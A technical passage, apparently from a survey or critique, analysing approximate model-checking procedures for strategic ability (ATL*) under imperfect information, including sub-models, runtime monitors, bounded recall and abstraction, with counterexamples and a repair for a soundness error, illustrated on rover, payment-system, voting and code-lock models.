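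φ3 is a similar case. Catta and colleagues keep its outer operator and obtain EF(*camera* ∧ *not-position* ∧ …), which is false because no state has both atoms. They conclude ⊥, which is correct, and their tool also reports ⊥. Under the printed rules, however, φ3 is true at sI in the positive sub-model. An atom that is true at the start state then replaces the whole formula, φ_E is true, and the answer is "?". The other two sub-models give no verdict either.

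The opposite problem occurs with ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F *arm*, where *arm* is true only at s1. Catta and colleagues use this formula to introduce the runtime monitor. The rover cannot force a check of its arm, because the mechanic chooses the component. The formula is false at sI in the positive sub-model that keeps s3, which is enough to show that it is false there in the full model. But because it is false at every retained state, no atom replaces it. The procedure tests EF *arm* instead, which is true, and gives no verdict.

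| Formula | Evidence from the atom at the start state | Evidence from path quantifiers | Answer under the printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *screen* | none | ⊤ | ? |
| φ3 | none | ⊥ | ? |
| ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F *arm* | ⊥ | none | ? |

For a formula with one strategic operator, such as the attack formula, a verifier can safely use evidence from both sub-models and CTL* checks, as long as the sub-model retains the start state. The preservation results justify using the sub-model, and the two CTL* implications justify using the checks. For the attack formula, the checks test AF *unsafe* and EF *unsafe* on the full model. They take little computation and need to be run only once, because they do not depend on the choice of sub-model.

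### The runtime monitor

If a pair of sub-models gives no verdict, phase 6 turns to the recorded run. Runtime verification checks what a system actually does instead of everything it could do. A monitor reads a finite history h and a path formula ψ without strategic operators, and gives one of three answers:

- ⊤ if ψ is true on every infinite continuation of h;
- ⊥ if ψ is false on every infinite continuation of h;
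- ? otherwise.

For F *unsafe*, the monitor returns ⊤ as soon as the run reaches an unsafe state, since nothing later can change this. Whether it returns ⊥ depends on which continuations of the run are considered. Catta and colleagues consider only those possible in the model. Once the payment system has reached H, it can never become unsafe, so under their definition the monitor should return ⊥. The 2022 definition by Ferrando and Malvone allows arbitrary continuations, including some that the system could never produce, so the monitor still returns "?".

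To get formulas it can monitor, the procedure deletes any remaining strategic operators in the two copies of φ from phase 5. It then builds a monitor for each copy. The procedure accepts ⊤ only from the monitor for the copy with the negative sub-model's atoms, and ⊥ only from the monitor for the copy with the positive sub-model's atoms. If neither monitor gives an acceptable answer, the procedure builds further monitors for the parts of φ that phase 4 did not settle. The final report lists which parts the model checker settled, which parts the monitors settled and which remain open.

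In the example of Catta and colleagues, the rover's recorded run is sI, s1, s4, s6. Deleting ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩ from ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F *arm* leaves F *arm*. The run passes through s1, where *arm* is true, so the monitor returns ⊤, even though the rover cannot make *arm* true alone. A runtime ⊤ shows what all agents can achieve together, not what the coalition in the formula can achieve, so the overall procedure keeps "?" as its answer and attaches the monitor's report.

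### Cost

The phases have these costs:

| Phase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Memoryless check | polynomial memory |
| Replacing negated atoms | polynomial time |
| Generating sub-models | exponential time in the size of the model |
| Checking the parts of φ on one pair | double exponential time in the size of φ |
| CTL* check for one pair | polynomial memory |
| Building the monitors for one pair | double exponential time in the size of φ |

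Once built, a monitor processes each new state of the run in a constant number of steps. Catta and colleagues give a bound for the whole procedure that is double exponential in the size of the formula and exponential in the size of the model.

Their proof of this bound assumes that there are at most as many pairs of sub-models as there are states in the model, which would make the number of pairs polynomial. In the section on their experiments, however, they correctly write that this number can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, 40 states in 20 look-alike pairs already give over a million pairs of sub-models. The same inconsistency appears in the 2022 paper. It does not affect the bound, because for a fixed formula the work on each pair takes at most exponential time in the size of the model, and exponentially many such steps still take exponential time.

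Catta and colleagues also describe the procedure as belonging to the same complexity class as ATL* model checking with perfect information and perfect recall. This is true if one measures the model and the formula together, because the double exponential in the formula dominates, but it is less informative for a short, fixed formula. With perfect information, checking the attack formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions. The procedure may have to repeat a check of this kind for every sub-model, so its running time can grow exponentially with the model. At one millisecond per sub-model, checking them all would take about 17 minutes for a model with 20 look-alike pairs and about 35 years for one with 40. The procedure may finish much sooner because it stops at the first definite verdict, but it can return "?" only after checking every sub-model.

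## Whether each verdict can be trusted

Catta and colleagues state in their soundness theorem that whenever the procedure returns a verdict other than "?", the formula is true in the model if and only if the verdict is ⊤. With the algorithms as printed, a verdict of ⊤ is always correct, but ⊥ can be wrong if an agent named in the formula cannot tell the start state from some other state. A small change to the procedure removes this error.

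### Why ⊤ is always correct

The procedure returns ⊤ when φ_A, the copy of φ with atoms from a negative sub-model and the path quantifier A, is true at the start state of the full model. To show that φ itself is then true, we can undo both replacements from the inside out:

- An atom from a negative sub-model appears only at states where the part it stands for is true in the full model. This is the first preservation result.
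- If ψ is true on every path from a state, any coalition can guarantee ψ there. A part that begins with A therefore stays true when we put the strategic operator back.

Each step restores a part that is true wherever its replacement was. Since the formula contains no negations, restoring that part cannot turn the whole formula from true to false. So if φ_A is true at the start state, φ is too.

No atom is true in a removed state, so removing states may prevent a verdict of ⊤ but cannot produce a wrong ⊤. This holds even if the start state is missing from the sub-model.

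The published proof is different, and one of its steps is invalid. The step assumes that if φ_A is true, then φ would also be true in the original model with every strategic operator replaced by A. The rover formula φ2 is a counterexample. Its verdict of ⊤ is correct, but with A throughout, the formula would mean that the mission succeeds whatever anyone does, which is false because the mechanic can decline. The theorem's claim about ⊤ still holds because the argument above does not need this step.

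### A wrong ⊥ in a model with four states

The procedure returns ⊥ when φ_E is false at the start state. This is safe only if the atoms from the positive sub-model do not make φ_E too hard to satisfy. According to the proof, they make it easier to satisfy because the labelled model "over-approximates" the original, meaning that some states may carry an atom even though the part of the formula it stands for is false there. Ferrando and Malvone relied on the same step in 2023.

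The step is right for retained states, but Phase 4 checks only those, so a removed state never receives an atom, even if the part is true there.

The following example does not come from the papers. It is a derivation from the printed algorithms. The model has one agent and four states:

- s is the start state, and s and t look alike to the agent.
- From both s and t, action L leads to u and action R leads to v.
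- The atom p is true only at u, and q only at v.
- The state u always leads back to s, and v always leads to t.

The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F(p ∧ F q) means that the agent can make p true and, at the same time or later, make q true. It is true at s because the agent can play L, return to s and then play R, which gives the path s, u, s, v. The histories ending at the two visits to s have different lengths, so a uniform strategy may choose a different action at each visit.

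Splitting on s and t gives two sub-models:

| Sub-model | True in the negative version at | True in the positive version at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| without s | no state | t, u, v | ⊥ |
| without t | s, u | s, u, v | ⊤ |

In the sub-model without s, u leads to the sink. No q can follow p in the negative version, but in the positive version every atom is true at the sink, so the formula is true at all three retained states. An atom therefore replaces the whole formula in φ_E. The procedure then checks for this atom at s, which cannot have it because s was never checked, so it evaluates φ_E as false and returns ⊥.

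The check of φ_A does not prevent this. That check does not replace the formula with an atom, so φ_A is AF(p ∧ F q), which is false because the agent could play R forever and never reach u.

Catta and colleagues do not specify an order for the sub-models, and the procedure stops at the first definite verdict. It correctly returns that the formula is true if it starts with the sub-model without t, but it returns the wrong answer if it starts with the other one, because it stops before checking the sub-model without t.

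### The same error on an attack formula

The error can also make the procedure miss an attack whichever order it uses. This happens in version 1 of the payment system if the agent's screen looks the same before a request arrives and after an unsafe payment. The agent then cannot tell the states s0 and U apart, and it can only wait in either. The attack formula is still true at s0, because the agent sees the type of the request at A1 or B1 and can choose L or R accordingly.

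There are now two pairs of look-alike states, s0 with U and A2 with B2, so the procedure generates four sub-models:

| Retained from the two pairs | Where the positive version makes the attack formula true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| s0 and A2 | s0, among others | none |
| s0 and B2 | s0, among others | none |
| U and A2 | U, among others | ⊥ |
| U and B2 | U, among others | ⊥ |

The first two sub-models cannot confirm the attack, because they contain no unsafe state except the optimistic sink. They cannot exclude the attack either. The other two contain U, where the attack formula is trivially true. The procedure replaces this formula with an atom and returns ⊥ because s0 lacks that atom. No sub-model gives ⊤, so the final answer is ⊥ whichever one the procedure checks first.

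The negated formula, ⟦agent⟧G *safe*, also receives ⊥. It is true at H in every positive sub-model, so the procedure replaces it with an atom too, and s0 lacks this atom in the last two sub-models. The procedure therefore rejects both a formula and its negation, although one of them must be true.

For attack formulas in general, a sub-model that omits the start state and keeps an unsafe state always produces ⊥, whatever the coalition can do.

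This is the more serious kind of error. A verdict of ⊥ on an attack formula means that the coalition cannot carry out the attack, and an engineer may deploy the system because of it. A wrong ⊤ would be a false alarm, which the engineer could investigate by looking for the supposed strategy and not finding one. A wrong ⊥ gives the engineer no such strategy to look for. The search by increasing horizon would eventually expose the error, and in the payment example it needs only three steps, but someone who trusts the verdict has no reason to run the search.

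For a requirement about defenders, such as ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G *safe*, the dangerous error would instead be a wrong ⊤, which the procedure never makes. A wrong ⊥ might lead to an unnecessary redesign.

### Keeping the start state

The repair is to accept ⊥ only from sub-models that contain the start state. To see why this is enough, suppose that φ begins with a strategic operator and is true at the start state of the full model. The second preservation result then implies that φ cannot be false at the start state of the positive sub-model. Phase 4 therefore gives the start state an atom for φ. This atom replaces φ in φ_E, so φ_E is true and the procedure does not return ⊥.

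If φ combines several strategic formulas with "and" and "or", the same argument applies to each of them. Each formula that is true at the start state has its atom there, so φ_E is true whenever φ is. Other removed states still have no atoms, but this no longer matters because the start state's atoms record everything that could be true there.

The change is easy to make. When the splitting loop splits on a pair that includes the start state, it keeps only the set that retains that state. This also reduces the number of sub-models, by a factor of k if one named agent has look-alike states and confuses the start state with k − 1 others. In the modified payment system, two of the four sub-models remain and the answer becomes "?". In the four-state example, only the sub-model without t remains and the answer is ⊤.

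Discarding the sub-models that lack the start state can lose a correct ⊤ for nested formulas. Suppose the start state a leads to b, where the agent can go to c with L or to d with R. State c leads to d, and d leads only to itself. The atom r is true only at c, and the agent cannot tell a from c. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨1⟩⟩X r is true at a. In the sub-model without a, the inner part ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X r is true at b, so every path from a reaches a labelled state in one step and the CTL* check returns ⊤. The sub-model without c gives no verdict. A verifier can avoid losing the ⊤ by keeping all sub-models and ignoring ⊥ from those without the start state.

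Someone who cannot change the program can instead run it on the negated formula and accept only ⊤. Since ⊤ is always correct, that verdict proves that the original formula is false. For the rover formula ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F *arm*, this works better than the direct check, because the printed rules give "?" for the formula itself but ⊤ for its negation.

Ferrando and Malvone imposed this condition in their 2022 paper on runtime verification, where every sub-model must contain the original start state. In their 2021 preprint and the 2023 version, each sub-model has its own initial state, which need not be the original one. The 2025 definitions do not require the original start state either, and the splitting loops printed in 2023 and 2025 can remove that state.

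The problem does not arise in the 2025 paper's two worked models, because every sub-model keeps the start state, which has no look-alike in either model. In the rover mission, only the three component states look alike. In the voting model, which describes a voter and a coercer, the only look-alike states are three in which the coercer waits before deciding on a punishment.

The results on random models are less certain. In some of these models, no agent can tell any two states apart, so each sub-model has one ordinary state and all but one sub-model omit the start state. Catta and colleagues counted how often the procedure returned a definite verdict but report no comparison with the true answers. If their program follows the printed loop, some of the verdicts they counted may be wrong.

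Their code is public in the GitHub repository strategyCTLRV, but they don't mention a check for the start state in their description of the tool. They also don't appear to have published an erratum. The modified payment system would be a good test of the code, because a program without the check returns ⊥ for it in every order.

### What a runtime verdict means

The runtime monitors whose results accompany a "?" also report ⊤ and ⊥, but these have a weaker meaning. For a monitor that reads a run from the start state and checks a path formula ψ, Catta and colleagues prove two results:

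- If the monitor returns ⊤, then Eψ is true, so all agents together can make ψ true.
- If the monitor returns ⊥, then Aψ is false, so ψ is not inevitable.

In the first case, the agents can repeat the actions that produced the run, and ψ is true however the run continues. They can do this despite partial observation because agents with perfect recall can reproduce any given run with uniform strategies. In the second case, ψ is false on every path that continues the run.

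Neither result shows what a particular coalition can force. For example, ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩X *arm*, which means that the rover can ensure an arm check in the next step, is false because the mechanic chooses the component. Yet the monitor returns ⊤ if the recorded run begins with sI and s1, and ⊥ if it begins with sI and s3. Both answers are correct, because an arm check is possible but not inevitable. They differ only because the mechanic chose differently in the two runs. The runtime ⊤ for ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F *arm* in the 2025 paper also depends on the mechanic's choice.

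Catta and colleagues use the example of a robot swarm to justify assuming full cooperation. Every robot wants the system to work properly, so it is reasonable to ask what all of them can achieve together. The assumption does not suit attack formulas, because the agents outside the coalition may not want to help. A runtime ⊤ for an attack formula means that the recorded run contains a breach, which is serious, but it does not show that the coalition can cause a breach whenever it wants.

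A runtime ⊥ is just as easy to overinterpret. In 2022, Ferrando and Malvone summarised it as "if the agents do not cooperate, they cannot achieve the goal". Version 1 of the payment system is a counterexample. The agent can force a breach alone in exactly three steps, but if it picks R after a type A request in a particular run, that run ends in H and a monitor for "unsafe after exactly three steps" returns ⊥.

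The soundness theorem in the 2022 paper contains a related error. It states that the formula obtained by replacing each coalition with the full set of agents is true exactly when the runtime verdict is ⊤. For the case of ⊥, the proof moves from "ψ is not true on every path" to "ψ is true on no path", which does not follow. The formula ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩X *arm* is again a counterexample. With the sub-model that keeps the wheels state and a run through s3, the 2022 procedure returns ⊥, even though the rover and the mechanic together can bring about an arm check. The 2025 theorem avoids this error because runtime results no longer affect the main verdict.

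For nested formulas, a runtime ⊤ can combine both kinds of evidence. Parts that the negative sub-model has settled keep their own coalitions, and the assumption of full cooperation applies only to the rest. The final report's list of parts settled by monitors is harder to interpret because it includes a part whether its monitor returned ⊤ or ⊥, and the printed algorithm does not record which.

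## Which attacks and which safe systems the method leaves undecided

With the start-state repair, every definite verdict is correct. For the attack formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F *unsafe*, the systems that receive the answer "?" can be described exactly. The results below are derived here from the definitions of Catta and colleagues, not taken from the papers.

To give the method its best chance, suppose that every sub-model keeps the start state s0 and that the verifier uses all the available evidence:

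- The answer is ⊤ if the attack formula is true at s0 in some negative sub-model, or if AF *unsafe* is true in the full model.
- The answer is ⊥ if the attack formula is false at s0 in some positive sub-model, or if EF *unsafe* is false in the full model.
- Otherwise the answer is "?".

### Excluding attacks

The second preservation result implies that a perfect-information check on the full model rules out every attack that a positive sub-model rules out. A further argument shows exactly which attacks the positive sub-models rule out.

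A set T of states is a trap if it contains no unsafe state and the opponents can always keep play inside it. That is, whatever joint action the coalition takes in a state of T, the opponents have a reply that leads to a state in T.

**A coalition with perfect information cannot force a breach from s0 if and only if some trap contains s0.** If s0 is in a trap, the opponents can answer any strategy by staying in the trap forever. Conversely, if the coalition cannot force a breach, the backward computation from the unsafe states stops without adding s0. The states it leaves out are all safe, and at each of them the opponents can answer every joint action of the coalition with a reply that leads to a left-out state, since otherwise the computation would have added the state. The left-out states therefore form a trap that contains s0.

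**A positive sub-model excludes the attack exactly when it retains every state of some trap that contains s0.** The coalition has perfect information in the sub-model, so the previous result applies. No trap contains the sink, because *unsafe* is true there, and transitions between retained states are the same in both models. The traps of the sub-model are therefore the traps of the full model that consist only of retained states.

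If no two states in a set look alike to any member of the coalition, the splitting loop generates a sub-model that contains the whole set. This is because whenever the loop splits on two look-alike states, at most one of them is in the set, so one branch keeps the whole set. So some positive sub-model excludes the attack if and only if there is a trap that contains s0 and in which no two states look alike to any member. The perfect-information check doesn't need the condition about look-alike states.

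That condition can keep the method from reaching a verdict. Suppose the payment agent first places a request in queue 1 or queue 2 and cannot tell afterwards which queue it is in. In either queue, the customer then confirms the payment, which makes it unsafe, or cancels it. The agent cannot force a breach, because the customer can cancel. But any trap that contains the start state must contain both queues, since the agent can choose either, and every sub-model lacks one of them. In each positive sub-model, the agent "wins" by choosing the missing queue. EF *unsafe* is true because the customer may confirm, so the CTL* check cannot rule out an attack either. The method returns "?", although a perfect-information check on the full model shows at once that there is no attack.

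The CTL* check for EF *unsafe* adds nothing to the perfect-information check, because if no breach is reachable, the states reachable from s0 form a trap. So a single perfect-information check on the full model excludes attacks at least as well as all the positive sub-models and the CTL* check together. The pooled bound excludes every attack that the perfect-information check excludes, and sometimes more.

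### Finding attacks

A negative sub-model confirms an attack only if the coalition can carry it out with a memoryless uniform strategy. This is because the coalition needs no memory inside the sub-model, and its memoryless strategy also works in the full model.

If the coalition can force a breach in the sub-model, it can do so without memory. Let W₀ be the set of retained unsafe states, and let Wₙ₊₁ contain Wₙ and every state where the coalition has a joint action that leads into Wₙ whatever the opponents do. These sets grow until they contain all the states from which the coalition can force a breach. At a state that first appears in Wₙ₊₁, the coalition plays a joint action that leads into Wₙ, a choice that depends only on the current state. Each step brings play at least one level closer to W₀, so the breach happens after finitely many steps.

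Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) describe this construction, called an attractor, for turn-based games in *Generalised Reachability Games*. *On the Synthesis of Mobile Robots Algorithms* (2014) describes as well known the result that a player who can win such a game can win it without memory. The argument above also works when all agents choose at once, because it requires the coalition's action to succeed against every choice by the opponents.

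The first preservation result implies that this sub-model strategy extends to a memoryless uniform strategy that wins in the full model. None of the sets Wₙ contains the sink, so plays from s0 stay among the retained states until the breach.

The other source of ⊤ is the CTL* check. If AF *unsafe* is true, every strategy, including the memoryless ones, leads to a breach. So the method never finds an attack that an exhaustive memoryless check would miss.

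A sub-model with m retained states can only confirm attacks that succeed within m − 1 steps, because each set Wₙ₊₁ adds at least one state to Wₙ until the growth stops. Forced breaches in general have no such computable bound on their length.

The method also leaves some memoryless attacks undecided. For example, the release screen of the payment system could have a third action, "override", which leads to U from both A2 and B2. An agent that always overrides needs no memory and does not need to know the request type. However, every sub-model lacks A2 or B2, and the opponent can steer play towards the missing state. AF *unsafe* is also false, because the agent could pick a harmless action instead. The method therefore returns "?" for this attack.

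Some negative sub-model confirms the attack exactly when the coalition has a winning strategy whose plays, up to the breach, never include two states that look alike to one of its members. If such a strategy exists, some sub-model retains every state the strategy visits, and the strategy wins in that sub-model. Conversely, if a negative sub-model confirms the attack, the strategy constructed above visits only states that the sub-model retains.

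The memoryless check in the first phase of the published procedure would find the override attack. The printed algorithm does not use the check's result for its verdict. A verifier who does use it loses nothing by skipping the negative sub-models for attack formulas.

A verifier can also avoid some unnecessary splitting by treating certain states as distinguishable from all others before it generates sub-models. These are the unsafe states and the states from which no breach is reachable. What an agent sees in them has no effect on whether the coalition can force a breach. This is valid for the attack formula, but not for goals that continue after the first unsafe state.

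### Goals that need memory in a fully observed region

Sub-models are more useful for goals with several stages. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor between a key store and a vault. It has to fetch a key, return to the corridor and then deliver the key to the vault, where it stays:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F(*key* ∧ F *delivered*)

Suppose an agent must fetch a key from a store and take it to a vault, passing through the same corridor on the way to each. A memoryless agent has to make the same choice in the corridor every time, so it either keeps returning to the store or goes to the vault without the key. An agent with recall can do the task easily, and it can see where it is throughout. If the model also has states that look alike to the agent, in a part of the building it can avoid, a negative sub-model that omits some of them still confirms the goal. The memoryless check does not confirm it. Neither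 does the perfect-information check, because its positive answers may depend on information the agent lacks. The rover formula φ2 is the published example of this case.

Bose and colleagues studied how much memory such tasks require in games where a player with perfect information has to visit k sets of target states in any order. The player may need as many as 2ᵏ − 1 memory states, or 1,023 for ten sets, but never more. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete even when each set has at most three states, though it takes only linear time when there is a single set. Checking even one sub-model can therefore take a lot of computation when the goal has many stages.

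A modeller can often remove the need for memory by storing progress in the states, as with the extra bit in the payment system. *The surprizing complexity of generalized reachability games* (2010) uses this idea in its proofs, where a memoryless winning strategy in the enlarged game gives a winning strategy with memory in the original. In the key example, one extra bit records whether the agent has fetched the key, and the goal becomes to reach the vault with the bit set. The memoryless check then finds the strategy if the agent can observe when each stage is complete. With k targets in any order, the model may need 2ᵏ copies of each state.

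Formulas with the dual operator are another case in which sub-models can do better than the memoryless check alone. Consider a guard who wants to bring the system to a state from which the agent cannot force a breach:

⟨⟨guard⟩⟩F ⟦agent⟧G *safe*

A memoryless check is unreliable for the inner part because it excludes strategies with recall. In version 1 of the payment system, for example, it would give the result that the agent cannot force a breach from s0. A negative sub-model gives a reliable "true" for both parts.

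However, a verifier can get the same result for this formula without sub-models by using a different check for each operator. It checks ⟦agent⟧ with perfect information for the agent, and ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩ with memoryless strategies under imperfect information. This works for every ATL formula, nested or not. Under perfect information, no ATL operator needs memory, so any strategy found for ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ in a negative sub-model extends to a memoryless uniform strategy in the full model. For ⟦Γ⟧, truth carries over from a negative sub-model to the full model even if Γ has perfect information in the full model, because the proof only has to restrict strategies, not extend them. The mixed check, applied from the innermost subformula outward, therefore finds each subformula true wherever the sub-models do. The same argument applied to the negated formula covers verdicts of ⊥.

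The sub-models therefore add something to these two checks only for ATL* formulas that are not in ATL, such as the fetch-and-deliver goal. They add nothing for the attack formula, which is in ATL.

### Both versions of the payment system

Version 1 of the payment system has an attack that depends on remembering the request type, and version 2 has none. In both versions, no other state is indistinguishable from the start state, so every sub-model keeps the start state.

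| Version | Look-alike states retained | Attack formula true in the negative sub-model at | Attack formula true in the positive sub-model at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 | A1, A2, U | every retained state except H |
| 1 | B2 | B1, B2, U | every retained state except H |
| 2 | A1, A2 | A1, A2, U | every retained state except H |
| 2 | A1, B2 | B2, U | every retained state except H |
| 2 | B1, A2 | A2, U | every retained state except H |
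| 2 | B1, B2 | B1, B2, U | every retained state except H |

In all six rows, the formula is false at s0 in the negative sub-model and true there in the positive one, because the opponent can always submit a request that leads to the sink. In the row that retains A1 and B2, both types of request lead to the sink, because A2, the state after A1, is missing. AF *unsafe* is false and EF *unsafe* is true in both versions. The method therefore returns "?" for both the attack in version 1 and the safe system in version 2.

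The results above explain both answers. In version 1, the opponent decides whether play reaches A2 or B2, so every winning strategy has to choose a different action in each, which no memoryless uniform strategy can do. In version 2, an agent with perfect information would win, so no trap contains s0 and no positive sub-model can exclude the attack.

The runtime monitor does not distinguish the two versions either. If the recorded run is s0, A1, A2, U, it reports ⊤ for both because a breach occurred.

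### The two gaps

Suppose a verifier runs the memoryless check and the perfect-information check in addition to the sub-models. The override attack and the two queues then receive definite verdicts. Two groups of systems remain undecided:

- **The memory gap:** the coalition can force a breach, but only by using memory at states that look alike to one of its members.
- **The ignorance gap:** the coalition cannot force a breach, but it could if it had perfect information.

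Together with the cases that the sub-models miss unnecessarily, this gives six possibilities for the attack formula:

| Is there an attack? | Reason | Memoryless and perfect-information checks | Sub-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | a winning strategy visits no two look-alike states | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| Yes | a memoryless strategy wins, but every winning strategy visits look-alike states | ⊤ | ? |
| Yes | only strategies with recall win | ? | ? |
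| No | a trap around s0 contains no look-alike states | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| No | every trap around s0 contains look-alike states | ⊥ | ? |
| No | the coalition lacks the information it would need | ? | ? |

"Look-alike" in the table means that some coalition member cannot tell the two states apart. In the second and fifth rows, the CTL* checks on the full model may still give a definite verdict.

Catta and colleagues give an example of the memory gap. In their voting model, a voter votes for one of two candidates and then either gives a coercer proof of the vote or refuses. After a waiting step, the coercer decides whether to punish the voter. The coercer sees what the voter hands over, but cannot tell apart the three states that follow the waiting step. The formula θ1 expresses that the coercer can punish the voter in every case except when the voter proves a vote for candidate 1. A coercer with recall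 can do this by remembering what it received before the wait. They note that θ1 is false for memoryless strategies, because the coercer would need to take different actions in states it cannot tell apart.

θ1 has the same form as the attack formula, with successful coercion in place of *unsafe*, so the results above apply. Each of the three sub-models retains one of the waiting states, and the voter can steer play towards one of the others. No negative sub-model confirms the threat, and no positive one excludes it, because a coercer with perfect information would succeed. The CTL* checks do not help either, since the coercer may or may not punish the right voters. The method returns "?" for a form of coercion that a voting system ought to prevent. The benchmark tables in the paper cover a different formula, about whether the voters can avoid punishment, and give no result for θ1.

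An attack can also fall into the memory gap when the agent remembers nothing useful about the current state. In Ferrando and Malvone's 2023 version of the rover mission, the rover has to check the component the mechanic picked without seeing which one it was. Their strategy tries the arm, the mast and the wheels in turn, so the rover only needs to count its attempts.

A system open to such an attack can closely resemble a safe one, as a lock with three possible codes shows. The owner secretly sets one of the codes, so an intruder cannot tell the three resulting states apart. Entering the right code leads to an unsafe state. In one design, a wrong code leaves the lock unchanged, and the intruder can try again. In the other, a single wrong code locks the intruder out permanently.

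The first design is in the memory gap because, with unlimited attempts, the intruder can force the lock open within three tries, but only by entering a different code each time. The second design is in the ignorance gap because an intruder who knew the code would get in. Each sub-model contains only one of the three codes, and the owner can always choose another, so the method returns "?" for both designs. The memoryless check also gives the same result for both designs, as does the perfect-information check.

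The ignorance gap matters because many security measures, such as passwords, hidden inspection times and concealed request types, protect a system only while the attacker doesn't know them. A positive sub-model gives the coalition perfect information about every retained state and counts every exit as a breach, so it cannot show that a secret keeps the system safe. An intruder who could make the "lucky guesses" described by Jamroga and colleagues would open both locks on the first attempt.

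### What the method offers despite the gaps

The method's main advantage is its generality. The exact algorithms work only for models that restrict what agents observe or which actions are public, whereas Ferrando and Malvone emphasise that their procedure accepts the whole class of models and every ATL* formula. The memoryless and perfect-information checks are just as general, but neither can confirm a goal that requires memory under partial observation. Checking the negative sub-models can confirm such a goal, as long as the agents can reach it without visiting states they cannot tell apart.

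A positive answer also comes with a strategy that the agents can carry out. Ferrando and Malvone write that if the verifier finds a strategy in a negative sub-model, "the same strategy can be used" in the original model. Once extended to the removed states, this strategy relies only on each member's own observations. A strategy found under pooled observation or perfect information may instead depend on facts that no member of the coalition can observe. An engineer could replay the strategy from the negative sub-model on the real system to test whether the model is accurate. This advantage is smaller for the attack formula, because a successful memoryless check also finds a usable strategy.

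Finally, because the problem is undecidable, no sound procedure that always stops can find every attack or recognise every safe system. Such a procedure therefore cannot completely close either gap, since the memoryless check already finds every attack outside the memory gap and the perfect-information check already recognises every safe system outside the ignorance gap.

If the procedure may run forever, the search by increasing horizon closes the memory gap, but no comparable search can close the ignorance gap.

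The method also leaves some requirements about defenders undecided. Under perfect information, a controller needs no memory to keep an invariant true, so a negative sub-model confirms ⟨⟨controllers⟩⟩G *safe* only if the controllers have a memoryless uniform strategy. If they must remember an earlier reading to act safely in states that look alike, the method returns "?". Dima and Ţiplea proved the problem undecidable for invariants, so no sound procedure that always stops can decide all these cases either.

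However, some "?" results occur on decidable problems. The payment system, the voting example and the code lock each have a single suspected agent, and the attack formula is decidable for one agent with perfect recall. Where the method returns "?" on these models, it does so because it cuts the model into fully observed parts. An exact algorithm would decide these cases.

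## Other approximations and the test results

Sub-models discard states and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Other methods for the same problem keep every state but discard old observations, the differences between look-alike states, or all of the agents' memory. What a method discards determines whether it can enter the memory gap or the ignorance gap. The results below about these gaps are derived from the published definitions.

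### Bounded recall

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone (2018), in *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities*, limit how far back each agent remembers. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2022) extended and implemented the method in a journal article with the same title. With recall bound n, an agent chooses its action based on what it observed in the last n states. Bound 1 is meant to give memoryless strategies. Model checking is decidable for any fixed bound, because a program can build a larger model whose states are histories of up to n original states, then check that model under memoryless strategies.

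The method gives ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ one of three values:

- true, if Γ has a strategy with recall bound n that guarantees ψ;
- false, if the agents outside Γ have a strategy with recall bound n that guarantees ¬ψ;
- undefined, in all other cases.

The value is "false" only if the opponents can guarantee ¬ψ, because a coalition Γ with no suitable strategy at recall bound n may still have one with more memory. If the opponents can guarantee ¬ψ, extra memory does not help Γ. A definite value at any bound therefore also holds for perfect recall, so the verifier can try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one. This search may never stop, for example in matching pennies, where neither player can force a win with any amount of memory.

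Like the search by increasing horizon, this search eventually finds every attack, because an agent with recall bound k remembers everything it needs for a breach within k steps. In version 1 of the payment system, bound 2 is enough because the agent only has to remember whether it saw A1 or B1 one step earlier. An intruder with unlimited attempts at the three-code lock needs bound 3. However, the 2022 version uses subjective ability, so it can miss an attack if a coalition member confuses the start state with another state.

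The method cannot decide cases in the ignorance gap, where the system is safe only because the agent lacks information. If the opponents have a strategy that keeps the system safe, the states that play can visit under this strategy form a trap, and a perfect-information check would exclude the attack too. Version 2 of the payment system falls in the gap, so its result stays undefined at every bound.

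Bounded recall also uses memory inefficiently, because an agent cannot keep one important fact and forget the rest. In the version of the shell game that Belardinelli and colleagues tested in 2022, the guesser sees a ball go under one of 20 shells, waits 20 steps and then guesses. Remembering one shell number would be enough, but an agent with bounded recall must retain its last 21 observations. The tool, an extension of the model checker MCMAS, returned "undefined" at bound 17 after 97 seconds and "true" at bound 21 after 73 seconds. With 30 shells and 24 waiting steps, it exceeded the one-hour limit at bound 21. In the same article, Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a device with only three memory states can carry out strategies that would require a very large recall bound.

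Even so, the tool has confirmed a threat of the kind that sub-models leave undecided. The 2022 tests include a variant of the voting formula θ1 in which a coercer must remember what each voter handed over until a waiting period ends. With two voters and six waiting steps, the tool confirmed the threat at bound 7 in 19 seconds. With three voters at the same bound, it gave no answer within an hour.

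### Three-valued abstraction

*An Abstraction-based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, 2019) keeps the agents' memory and simplifies the states instead. It merges states that look alike to the agents, which gives them perfect information about the resulting abstract model. If a coalition has several members, a merged group must contain every state that any member confuses with a state already in the group. Otherwise a strategy for the abstract model could require a member to act on a difference it cannot see.

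These groups can become large. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) describes two trains and a controller at a junction. The first train cannot tell s1 from s2, or s3 from s4, and the controller cannot tell s2 from s3. So for a coalition of this train and the controller, all four states belong in one group.

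When the method merges states into a group, an atom that is true in some of them and false in others has an undefined value in the group. Transitions are again either "must" (certain) or "may" (possible). To confirm that a coalition can reach a goal, the method restricts the coalition to actions that are certainly available and gives the opponents every possible transition. To refute this, it does the reverse.

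Sub-models miss the override attack on the payment system, but the abstract model confirms it because "override" always leads from the merged state to U.

Without the override action, no transition from the merged state to U or to H is certain. The method therefore can't confirm or rule out an attack, so the value is undefined in both versions of the payment system.

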